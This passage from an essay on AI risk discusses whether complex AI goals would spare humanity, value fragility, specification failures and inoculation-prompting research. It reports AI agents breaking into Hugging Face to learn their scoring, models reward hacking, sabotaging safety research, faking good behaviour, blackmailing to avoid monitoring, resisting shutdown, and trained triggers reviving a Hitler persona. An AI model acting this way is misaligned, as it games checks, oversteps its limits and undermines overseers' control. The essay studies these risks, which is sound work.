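The attack doesn't show that the agents' final goal was simple. They may have wanted a high score for its own sake, or understanding the scoring may have served various habits that training had rewarded. A patient schemer would have had a reason to avoid such a conspicuous attack, though schemers can misjudge their situation. According to METR, some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the rest of the group, which doesn't fit an agent that cares only about its own score. These agents may have cared about the group's success, or they may have been copying how people behave in teams. The investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, so any account of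 the motives is tentative.

People disagree about how much the behavior of current models tells us about their goals. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that millions of people use AIs every day in new situations and rarely, if ever, catch them plotting to kill everyone, though Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict such plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares regard language models as noisy evidence, because developers trained them to imitate people and to come across as friendly chatbots. The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle the disagreement. The agents did something on a large scale that nobody had asked them to do, but METR's account of their motives doesn't suggest that they wanted to hurt anyone.

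Watching more of the same behavior won't reveal which motive lies behind it. *From personas to intentions* calls for new tools to distinguish between competing explanations of a model's motives. In one existing test of this kind, developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should accept, while a model that wants influence after training should refuse, because accepting would expose it.

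Researchers could use similar tests to study how complex a model's goal is. They could change one feature of a task at a time, such as the score, the audience, the effect on other people or the quality of the result, and see which changes affected what the model tried to achieve. If only the score mattered, even in situations quite unlike those in training, that would be good evidence of a simple goal. If dozens of features mattered, and no short rule explained how the model weighed them, its goal would probably be complex.

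## Whether a complex goal would spare humanity

The usual reason for expecting a paperclip maximizer to kill people has little to do with how simple paperclips are. Suppose researchers ran such tests and found that a very capable AI had a final goal that took a thousand pages to describe. Many people would be relieved that it wasn't a paperclip maximizer, but the same reason for expecting it to kill people could still apply.

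### Why different goals call for the same means

Instrumental convergence starts from a simple fact about choice. An agent with more plans to choose from can do at least as well by its own goal as it could with fewer, because it can ignore the extra plans. If A is the set of plans a machine could carry out now, and B is a larger set that includes all of A, then for every utility function U

best U in B ≥ best U in A

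This is true whether U takes ten bits to write down or ten billion. A machine can carry out more plans if it has more energy, raw materials, computers and time, and it has to stay switched on to carry out any.

The inequality doesn't show that a machine would seize everything it could reach, because the two sides may be equal. A machine whose only goal was to finish one crossword, for example, would have no use for a second power station. Taking resources also requires effort and carries risk, especially when somebody else is using them.

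Two agents can compete for resources even when their goals don't conflict. Katja Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' survey of weak points in the case for catastrophe, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. A world of red cubes could satisfy both. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two would probably compete for it.

People use land and energy that a machine could use for its goal. They might also switch it off, or build a rival. A powerful machine that always acts on its goal will push them aside if

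G > C + V

where G is how much better the machine could do with people's resources and without their interference, C is what it would lose by attacking them, including the risk of defeat and the loss of any useful work they do, and V is how much its goal itself values their being alive and unharmed. All three are in units of the machine's own score. In the standard paperclip story, V is zero.

Whether a goal would spare humanity doesn't depend on the length of its description. "Leave the Earth alone" is a short goal that would spare everyone, if the machine interpreted it as we do. Making as many ornamental clocks as possible to a thousand pages of specifications would be a very complex goal, but a machine pursuing it would need the same steel and electricity as one making paperclips.

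C might be large for quite a long time, whatever the machine's goals are. Grace argues that people get most of their power from shared knowledge and tools, and only a little from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A machine somewhat cleverer than any person might therefore gain more by working in the human economy than by trying to replace it.

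That would protect people only while the AI needed them. Grace expects AI systems to be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating with one another. If AI systems could eventually run the mines and power stations themselves, C would fall, and people's survival would depend much more on V.

### What Yudkowsky told Ngo

Ngo argued that greater intelligence makes goals simpler. Yudkowsky replied that it did not matter whether the squiggles an AI might make were small or simple. His argument would apply equally to a machine that filled the universe with giant mechanical clocks, because it requires only that whatever the machine makes has no value "even from a very cosmopolitan and embracing perspective".

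Yudkowsky thought small patterns were a natural guess, and Ngo asked how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question before that day. He guessed odds of one to three, meaning that about one uncontrolled superintelligence in four would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles. He added that this didn't sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction.

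Multiplying or dividing odds of one to three by a hundred gives that margin a range from about 0.3% to 97%, so we can learn very little from the figure about how common squiggle maximizers would be. But Yudkowsky's expectation of extinction doesn't depend on them, because his central guess is that three out of four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on something else, and he expects those to kill us too.

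Ngo also pointed out that clocks aren't very complicated, and asked whether an AI's goals might be as complicated as a typical person's preferences about how civilization should be organized. Yudkowsky answered that it wouldn't shock him if they were far more complicated. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters during training, might create preferences much faster than evolution and learning do in animals. If a significant fraction of those preferences survived the AI's reflection on its own values, the result could be more intricate than anything in a human mind. He thought training was much more likely to create the preferences than reflection was to preserve them. Alternatively, a lot of strange detail might appear in the AI's first attempt at reflection and become permanent.

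*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, takes a similar view. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained AI to have preferences that are complicated, strange and almost impossible to predict. They imagine a company training a chatbot to delight customers. Even if the chatbot ended up wanting exactly that, a very powerful version might prefer customers it had drugged or bred to be easy to delight. If training had gone slightly differently, it might prefer artificial customers, or something that didn't resemble a customer at all.

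So even if the sophistication argument were correct, it would only make one illustration of the main argument for extinction less realistic, without refuting the argument itself.

Yudkowsky has also objected to calling the paperclip maximizer monomaniacal. He says that writers use a machine with one goal because its calculations are easier to explain, and that a machine with a hundred goals would give the same result. Humans want thousands of things, but we would also look monomaniacal to a being that cared only about arranging dust specks into prime-numbered heaps, because none of the things we want is such a heap.

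He goes further and says the number of things a machine wants does not affect the outcome. People need one of those things to be a universe of conscious beings who enjoy themselves and care about each other. He puts the chance of this at about zero, whether the machine's utility function has one term or a thousand, just as a hundred monkeys at typewriters are for practical purposes no more likely than one to produce Shakespeare.

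We can check when the number of terms matters. If a goal has n terms, and each has an independent probability p of being one that protects people, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a billion, a thousand terms give people only about a one-in-a-million chance of being part of the goal, and Yudkowsky is right to ignore that chance. But if p is 1%, a hundred terms raise it to 63%. A complex goal could therefore be safer than a simple one if p isn't tiny, because each term is another chance for people to be included.

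Training on human writing might raise p a lot. Yudkowsky answers that monkeys typing letters in the patterns common in English would be far more likely to produce Shakespeare, but still never would. This is convincing if the machine's goal must match human values as exactly as a printed play matches the original. But people might survive with a much looser match, so we need to know how much, and how accurately, a machine would have to care about them for that to happen.

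### Sixteen goods and one budget

Imagine a machine with a fixed quantity of resources, R, to divide among several goods. Let xᵢ be the amount it spends on good i, cᵢ the cost of one unit of that good, and wᵢ the weight that the good has in its goal. If every unit is worth as much as the one before, the score is

U = w₁x₁/c₁ + w₂x₂/c₂ + …

Each extra unit of resources used on good i then adds wᵢ/cᵢ to the total value, however much of that good already exists. The machine gets the most value by putting all its resources into the good with the highest wᵢ/cᵢ, which is why the machine that valued sixteen kinds of object might have made only teapots.

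People would do badly under this rule even if the machine valued them a lot. Suppose supporting one person for a lifetime takes as many resources as making a million paperclips. A machine that valued a person's life as much as 999,999 paperclips would make only paperclips.

Now suppose that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and that the score follows a logarithm:

U = w₁ ln(x₁/c₁) + w₂ ln(x₂/c₂) + …

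An extra bit of resources spent on good i adds wᵢ/xᵢ, which shrinks as xᵢ grows. The machine will keep moving resources toward whichever good gains most from them, until the gain is the same everywhere. At that point the spending on each good is proportional to its weight:

xᵢ = R × wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The costs don't affect the shares, because ln(x/c) equals ln x − ln c and the machine's choice doesn't change ln c.

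| What the machine values | People's share, linear value | People's share, logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips only | None | None |
| Sixteen goods, but not people | None | None |
| Sixteen goods, with 1% of the weight on people | None, unless people give the best return | 1% |
| People only | Everything | Everything |

Adding fifteen other goods to a goal of making paperclips does not help people unless people are among them. Giving people 1% of the weight makes an enormous difference under the logarithmic rule but usually none under the linear one. People's survival therefore depends on whether the goal includes them at all and on how quickly the value of additional amounts of other goods declines.

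One percent of the Sun's output would be about 22 million times as much light as the Earth receives now, since the Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion. Even a far smaller weight on human survival might be enough to spare humanity. A machine whose values were logarithmic in resources would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth its sunlight, so a very slight preference for the people already here to survive could outweigh the loss. A machine with linear values would have to care about those people more than about all the paperclips it could make with that light.

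The logarithmic formula makes it too easy to conclude that people would be spared, because the score is minus infinity if any good gets nothing, so the machine can never neglect one completely. Replacing ln(x/c) with ln(1 + x) makes complete neglect possible. If paperclips have 99% of the weight and people 1%, people get nothing until the machine has more than 98 units of resources, where one unit is the amount that would raise a good's score from zero to ln 2 times its weight. A machine might therefore neglect people while it had few resources and want them once it had many, by which time they could be dead. A machine that planned ahead would have a reason to keep some people alive.

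Developers might prefer to build machines with values of the second kind. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to language models' choices about human lives. This result is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show how a superintelligence would divide a galaxy.

The example also assumes that "people" means the same thing to the machine as it does to us. If the machine counted anything with a human brain as a person, it could use its 1% of resources on brains in jars, which need fewer resources than people with houses and gardens. Setting aside a share for people wouldn't help those now alive if the machine could get more of what it called people by replacing them. Some goals that mention people, such as having humans who always obey, could even be worse for them than the goal of making paperclips.

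### Whether small errors ruin everything

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that value is fragile, meaning that a future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He wrote that leaving out any one of several values could ruin everything. If a machine had all our values except our dislike of boredom, it might replay one excellent experience forever. If it lacked only our concern for contact with reality, it might put everyone in a pleasant simulation. If it lacked only our concern for consciousness, it might build a flourishing civilization in which nobody feels anything.

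The closest thing Carlsmith has found to a formal argument for this is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Suppose a machine has a score that differs slightly from what we really value. Among ordinary options, the two go together, just as people who smile more are usually happier. But a powerful machine searches a much larger set of options, including ones where it rebuilds people's faces so that they can't stop smiling. If the score and our values are unrelated across that larger set, the highest-scoring option will be worth about as much to us as a random arrangement of matter, which is close to nothing.

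Carlsmith doesn't think this argument proves that a machine's goal has to be exactly right. Its defenders would need to say much more about when and why the two measures diverge. A machine might also search less hard, or have a score that stays close to our values even in strange cases.

Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples each remove one component of value completely. They don't show what happens if every component is present but slightly off, which she thinks is the more likely mistake for a system that learns from a lot of data.

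The budget example shows how different these mistakes can be. Suppose we value friendship and knowledge equally, with logarithmic value, and a machine divides resources between them for us. If it gets the weights slightly wrong and spends 55% on one and 45% on the other, we are as well off as if it had split

√(0.55 × 0.45) / 0.5 ≈ 99.5%

of the resources correctly. The error costs us half a percent. If the machine gives knowledge no weight at all, it spends nothing on knowledge, and the formula puts our loss at infinity.

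Grace compares human values with human faces. A face without a nose no longer looks like a typical human face, so faces are also fragile in Yudkowsky's sense. But programs that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might, and a person writing down human values from memory might also leave out something essential. Grace thinks the plan in 2009 was closer to writing values down from memory. She also can't think of a small, concrete difference in values that training would plausibly leave behind and that would be catastrophic. For example, a machine that valued satisfaction slightly more than we do, relative to joy, doesn't sound catastrophic to her.

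Her comparison is a good reply to the idea that human values are too complicated for a machine to learn. It is weaker against extremal Goodhart, because drawing a typical face is different from searching for the image that scores highest as a face. When researchers search for images that a recognition network scores very highly, they often get patterns that people can't recognize as anything. Similarly, a machine that imitated good behavior might stay close to human values, but one that used the same knowledge as a target to maximize might find outcomes that score highly and that people wouldn't recognize as good. For example, it might give friendship the right weight but accept a poor imitation of a friend.

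Grace also admits that schemers are a large exception. If training produces one, its real values don't have to be close to those in its training examples, and more examples won't necessarily bring them closer.

### People as each other's paperclip maximizers

According to Grace, different people would hold a range of values even after long reflection, and one person might reach different values depending on how the reflection went. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to some other human. She concludes that alignment doesn't need to be perfect, only close enough, though nobody knows how close that is.

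Carlsmith uses the same observation to question the fragility argument. He has friends who would be content to repeat the best possible experience forever, or to live in simulated bliss. If Yudkowsky is right that such values would destroy nearly everything worthwhile, and if these friends would still hold them after reflection, then from Yudkowsky's point of view the friends are in effect paperclip maximizers.

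Small disagreements could become large ones in the same way. Classical utilitarians want to increase pleasure and reduce suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Both groups give similar advice about hospitals and famines, but with unlimited power one might fill the universe with bliss and the other might prefer it empty. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about which exact pattern of matter is most pleasant. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through a city and end up on opposite sides of it.

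One could reply that people have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, so their values will converge if they think for long enough. A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?* objects that Yudkowsky relies heavily on this psychological unity even though humans can vary a lot. Carlsmith calls convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. The argument from extremal Goodhart also doesn't specify how small a difference in values must be to be harmless. Taken to its limit, it implies that none of us should trust anyone else with the future, or even ourselves next year, since reading a good book might have changed our values slightly by then.

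Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people, if they controlled the future, would do far better than an AI that filled it with paperclips. They wouldn't kill everyone, and they would make the future a good place to live. If so, some differences in values are not fatal even under extreme optimization, and finding out why would help us judge which differences in an AI's values would be fatal. One possible reason is that selfish wishes can be fully satisfied, so someone with a galaxy might meet every wish for their own comfort and use the rest for other people. Carlsmith points out that if this is what makes humans safe for one another, developers might try to give AIs values that can be fully satisfied too.

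His comparison shows that we can't conclude everyone would die just because an AI's values didn't exactly match ours. But it doesn't show that an AI's values would be close enough to ours for us to survive. Humans might be close enough to one another, while a machine that started from different drives might not be close enough to us.

### Machines that don't push very hard

All these arguments assume a machine that takes every good opportunity to advance its goal. Real systems can't do that, since working out the best action in every situation would take far more computing power than anyone has. Grace calls systems "pseudo-agents" if they push toward some result without consistently maximizing anything, and she counts humans among them.

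She illustrates the range with thermostats that all have the same simple goal of keeping one room at 68 degrees. A basic one switches the heating on and off. A better one might also open the windows. One much further along the range might upgrade the house, pay for research, influence the culture and build a mining empire, and only this last machine is a danger to the world.

At the harmless end, Grace imagines a robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north if it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy without ever looking for a new way to do so. Even if G > C + V, this robot wouldn't act on the inequality, because it never compares the world with people in it to the world without them.

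She also doubts that companies would want the dangerous end of the range. If powerful maximizers tend to cause disasters whenever their goals are slightly wrong, weaker ones should cause smaller disasters first, and customers would notice. Employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who pursues the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. The most profitable machine might therefore pursue its goals hard enough to be useful but not hard enough to do serious damage.

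A machine might still change itself to become more consistent. An agent with circular preferences loses out, as the tea drinker who kept paying for swaps did, so it has a reason to repair them. Grace replies that repairs can fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that something is wrong with how it ranks oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, but its preferences are still circular. She suspects that most repairs would do better than this, but says that nobody has shown how fast this process would go, or how far it would have to go before the machine became dangerous.

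Short-term goals could also keep a machine harmless. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time earning money to invest in better chess. People seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so Grace doubts there would be much commercial demand for machines that do, although training might produce unintended long-term goals.

Grace wrote this in 2022, before companies sold agents that work on their own for hours at a time. Such agents have proved very useful, and developers have pushed hard to make them more persistent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent several days pursuing their aim by a route nobody had intended, which is roughly what she hoped weak pseudo-agents wouldn't do. But their target was limited, and they showed no sign of wanting to run the world. The incident weakens the claim that demand will keep machines timid, but an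 unauthorized break-in is still far from the mining empire.

An AI that pursues its goal weakly might spare people whether the goal is simple or complex. An AI that makes paperclips with little effort might be safer than one that relentlessly pursues a thousand subtle aims, none of which involve people. Having many competing aims could still make an AI safer, whether or not the aims are subtle, because it might pursue each one less relentlessly.

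### Whether an alien goal could have worth of its own

Someone might accept that a machine with a complex goal would kill us and still think the future it created could be good. If it filled the galaxy with curious, affectionate minds unlike ours, killing humanity would still be a terrible crime, but the universe would have more value than one full of paperclips.

Yudkowsky accepts that this would matter, which is why he says the squiggles must be worthless even from a very broad-minded point of view. But he thinks it unlikely. He predicts that the superintelligence that wipes us out won't want other happy minds around, or even want to become happy itself. On the opposing view, an AI might have curiosity and a liking for variety among its basic goals, especially if it had learned from human culture or if such motives helped it explore. It might then create a world we would find interesting,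 even if we were no longer there to see it.

Complexity alone wouldn't make a future valuable. A universe arranged to match a billion pages of random digits would have a very long description, but it would be no better than one full of squiggles. Hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, has a much shorter description, and some people would consider a universe full of it close to ideal. On most views, a future's value depends on whether anyone in it is conscious and what their lives are like.

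Another view is that satisfying any agent's preferences is good in itself, so a machine's preference for paperclips would have some weight. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer), Carlsmith rejects the pure form of this view, on which only the satisfaction of preferences matters. It has problems with paperclip maximizers, with people who don't exist yet, and above all with sadists, whose wish to hurt others would count in favor of letting them do it. But he thinks writers on AI safety sometimes make the opposite mistake and give the preferences of strange beings no weight. He notes that Yudkowsky deliberately discourages his readers from sympathizing with Clippy.

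A person could give an alien mind's wishes some weight and still oppose building it. Nearly all of the eight billion people alive want to go on living. Someone who cared about every agent's preferences would have to count theirs too, and would have a strong reason to prefer a future in which the machine got its share of the galaxy without taking the Earth.

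## How much depends on the prompt and the specification

Many people take the paperclip story as a lesson about wording. They think a careless request led to the disaster and a more careful one would have prevented it, so making AI safe mostly means learning to say exactly what we want.

### Midas and the burning building

In the Greek myth, King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, then found he couldn't eat. Writers on AI call it a "Midas problem" when a powerful agent delivers exactly what someone requested, but the request left out something that person cared about. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying a stated goal in a way that violates what the people who set it intended. In one of his examples, people tell a machine to make them smile, and it paralyzes their facial muscles into permanent grins. If they forbid it to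 interfere with their muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask to be happy instead, it can put electrodes in their pleasure centers.

Yudkowsky worked through one such request in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines a device called an Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't rush in, but you have the pump. It doesn't understand English, though it can pick out your mother from a photograph, so you set it to favor outcomes in which she is far from the center of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

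You could add a clause that rules out explosions, then keep adding clauses. The table arranges some of the outcomes Yudkowsky mentions as a series of such fixes.

| Request | An outcome that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Get my mother far from the center of the building | The gas main explodes and throws her body out |
| … without scattering the building | She falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck |
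| … and keep her alive | She comes out horribly burned |
| … and uninjured | A giant purple monster carries her out and traumatizes her |
| … and without frightening her | A wormhole drops her on a desert island |
| … and keep her in touch with her family and friends | Somebody else dies in her place |

One more clause would close most of these gaps, but the last is harder to close. You would probably accept the family dog's death to save your mother, but not a stranger's. You might hesitate if the death were that of a convicted murderer who chose to risk his life for her, or if saving her meant losing every copy of a piece by Bach. To cover such cases, the wish would have to state how much of each thing you would give up for each of the others, in combinations you have never thought about. Yudkowsky concludes that a safe wish would have to include an entire human morality.

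People overlook these gaps because they never seriously consider plans they find abhorrent. *Value is Complex and Fragile* compares the problem to a cake recipe that has to tell the cook not to use squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas. Yudkowsky gives a real example from biology, in which some early biologists expected that selecting for small populations would produce animals that restrained their breeding. When researchers tried this in the laboratory, the animals instead became cannibals and ate the young females.

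How badly a loose request turns out also depends on how hard the device pushes. Let P(x) be the ordinary chance of an outcome x, and r(x) the chance that the pump resets time if x happens. The chance of ending up with x is then proportional to

P(x) × (1 − r(x))

If the pump resets 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favor of tails. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that firefighters have a one in ten chance of rescuing your mother, and an explosion has a one in a million chance of throwing her clear. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the pump's settings favor it by more than 100,000 to 1. On a mild setting, a firefighter would probably rescue her even though the wish was badly worded. The exact wording matters most when a machine searches very hard for extreme results.

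### Whether a clever machine would know what we meant

The Outcome Pump has no concept of a mother, but a superintelligence would. The psychologist Steven Pinker finds it incoherent to imagine a machine that is brilliant enough to overpower humanity but wrecks the world through an elementary misunderstanding. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that a machine that couldn't tell the difference between maximizing human pleasure and putting everyone on a dopamine drip would misunderstand many other things, including how to aim a weapon, and so would never become powerful enough to be a threat.

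Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered that the genie knows what you meant but doesn't care. His argument depends on programmers writing the AI's goal before they or the AI understand human values in detail. They write it into what he calls a seed, an early program that later improves itself into a superintelligence. The superintelligence will eventually understand what the programmers meant, perhaps better than they do, but it will still act on what they wrote.

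To fix this by writing "do what we really meant" into the seed, the programmers would have to define that phrase in terms the seed could compute. Any mistake in their definition would become a mistake in the goal, and they couldn't ask the superintelligence for help because it wouldn't exist yet.

Loosemore is right that a machine with crude concepts would be easy to defeat, and Bensinger is right that better concepts wouldn't change a goal the machine already had. But Bensinger's reply assumes that programmers must fix the goal before the machine understands language. Language models, however, learn what people mean in pretraining, before developers have finished shaping what the models do with that knowledge.

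### What language models changed

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this reversal should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguished between understanding human values, specifying them and caring about them. A machine might understand our values but lie about them or stay silent. To specify them, people need a way to find out how good or bad any outcome would be. Even then, someone would have to get a machine to care about the answers.

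Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. He claims that MIRI expected it to be hard to specify those values, and also hard to get a machine to care about them. He argues that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had made real progress on specifying them. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people intended rather than what they literally said. Barnett thought it was on the way to judging outcomes about as well as an ordinary person.

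His evidence about what MIRI used to think is fairly good. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said that Mickey's instructions left out many things Mickey cared about. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that AI would become so good at language so early.

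In a note from May 2024, Yudkowsky objects to people who read his essay on wishes as a prediction that machines wouldn't understand us. He says the essay is about how much information has to get into a superintelligence's goals. But Yudkowsky is responding to a claim that Barnett explicitly disowned, so he doesn't refute Barnett's main point, which is that developers no longer have to write that information down if a language model already contains most of it in a form people can consult.

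A stronger answer is that the model's judgments are only a stand-in for human values. Developers train the model to give answers that people approve of, and a powerful machine searching for the outcomes it rates highest might find ones that it rates highly by mistake, as in Carlsmith's argument about extremal Goodhart. Connecting the model to the machine is also a problem, because a machine rewarded whenever the model approves may learn to pursue the reward signal and take control of whatever produces it. Other critics say that our values are what we would endorse after long reflection, which may differ from what a model or a person says when asked.

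Barnett's argument largely removes the need for a long wish. A present-day language model could pick out the outcomes in the table that a worried son or daughter would reject, without anyone listing them beforehand. But its reliability on cases that people can easily judge doesn't show how well it would judge outcomes that a superintelligence had searched for. Barnett's standard of ordinary human judgment is also more demanding than it looks, since a person might judge badly too if a superintelligence was trying to deceive them.

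*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* goes further and treats GPT-4's good behavior as evidence that it has learned good conduct that carries over to new situations. Barnett grants that the model might only be predicting human morality, or even lying about its motives, but finds these explanations less plausible. He also says that GPT-4 being easy to align doesn't mean smarter-than-human systems will be. That caution was sensible, because agents have since had many more opportunities to do things nobody asked for.

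### Three places where a specification can fail

Users specify what they want in a prompt, and developers specify it in the reward or the written principles they use in training. Training then produces a goal, or a bundle of habits, that may match neither. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. The prompt is flawed if the user forgets to say that the agent mustn't edit the tests. The reward is flawed if developers score the agent only on how many tests pass, because it can then get full marks by cheating. This is called outer misalignment. Inner misalignment is when the reward is sound but the agent still learns to pursue a high score over a working program.

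Careful wording can fix most bad prompts, as long as the agent is trying to do what its user wants. The user can add a sentence about the tests, and if the user leaves it out, a good agent will often guess what was meant or ask before doing anything drastic. Careful wording can also improve written principles, but it can't fix a faulty automatic test. Nobody writes the goal that training produces, so words can affect that goal only by changing what the model learns.

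A clear prompt can still fail because of a habit the model learned in training. For a long time, ChatGPT tended to write rhyming poems even when users asked for ones that didn't rhyme, although it could correctly tell them which words rhymed.

The same can happen with limits on what an agent may do. Suppose a developer tells an agent to change only the files in one folder, and in tests it sometimes changes files elsewhere. The developer stated the limit and the agent didn't reliably keep to it, so this isn't the Midas problem. The cause could be a vague limit, a reward for finishing tasks by any available route, or a goal that conflicts with the limit. A clearer prompt would fix only the first of these. In experiments, some models have interfered with their own shutdown even when the prompt told them to allow it, and the wording strongly affected how often they did so.

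### Asking for bad behavior in order to prevent it

Since 2025, researchers have found that the wording of training prompts can change what a model learns from the same answers. In a technique called inoculation prompting, developers who expect a model to learn a bad habit from its training data instruct it in the training prompts to show that habit, then remove the instruction after training.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer math questions in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned to do both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and left the answers unchanged, the model still answered in English at test time, but often in capitals. When they instead added an instruction to use capitals, it learned Spanish without the capitals.

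The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the answers more likely under the model's own predictions. This kind of training changes a model more when the model gave the correct next word a low probability. A Spanish answer is very unlikely after an ordinary prompt but likely after an instruction to speak Spanish, so training with the instruction does much less to make the model speak Spanish all the time. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the instruction had to describe the unwanted behavior, and a similar-looking one that didn't had no such effect.

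Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) also developed this technique, in *Inoculation Prompting*, for cases where the training signal rewards cheating. They trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programs that passed the one test in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. To inoculate the model, they asked in every training prompt for code that would pass only that test. When they removed this request after training, the model cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than one trained on the same programs with ordinary prompts. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model was also better at the task than it had been before training.

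The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which the user always solved a math problem correctly, which taught it to agree with users even when they were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" helped prevent this, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. The instructions that worked best were generally those that most strongly produced the bad behavior before training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions produced cheating before training, so the researchers couldn't use this measure to predict which would work best. Developers can therefore test candidate prompts before training, but the test isn't very reliable.

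The stakes are higher when a narrow bad habit spreads into wider misbehavior, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model that has learned to write insecure code may start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. An Anthropic study published in November 2025 found the same kind of spread from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the study's models learned to cheat on coding tasks and went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake good behavior. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehavior.

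The reward was equally flawed in both versions, and both kinds of model learned to exploit it. The versions differed in how the prompt described the cheating. A model that cheats against its developers' wishes may learn that it is the sort of system that defies them, while one that cheats with permission need not learn that. So a few words in a training prompt can influence the motives that training produces, although nobody can write those motives directly.

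Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B, whose parameters are public. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and gave the model hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They measured eight kinds of misbehavior in long simulated conversations. They also tested whether the model would use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that could monitor its thoughts, and whether it would frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt had average scores between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Models that learned to cheat with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. But Jose and Stastny note that another group trying to replicate Anthropic's result found no measurable benefit from inoculation, so it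 may not work for every model or training setup.

Before the coding tasks, they also tried to give the model a favorable view of reward hacking by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described it as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. This worked by every test of belief: the model spoke favorably of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehavior scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, worse than those of the models trained without these documents.

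There were four runs with the documents and five without, and all four scored higher than all five. If the documents made no difference, the chance of that would be

1 / (number of ways to choose 4 runs from 9) = 1/126 ≈ 0.8%

The difference is therefore probably real, though it comes from one model and one set of documents. In a separate test, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did shape what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the association between cheating and being bad. The experiment also shows that a model can seem to sincerely accept a principle even when that principle doesn't control what it learns next.

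Other attempts to inoculate a model early have gone better. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports results for models that were later trained on risky advice. In one comparison, early inoculation reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 49% to 21% on the subject of that training and from 41% to 17% on other subjects. About one answer in five was still misaligned. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the subject of the training and about equally well on others.

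### When the words become a trigger

A model that learns to cheat only when someone permits it may start cheating again when it sees similar words. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models whose training prompts included a sentence about a loophole. They used the loophole nearly every time while the sentence was there, and almost never after the researchers removed it. Developers want the cheating to stop when the sentence is removed, but this result also means that the models still have the habit.

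In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for words that would bring such habits back. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 innocent-looking personal questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favorite composer. When a question used the answer format from those 90 examples, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers inoculated other models by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Most of these models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time when the prompt included that instruction, and almost never when it didn't.

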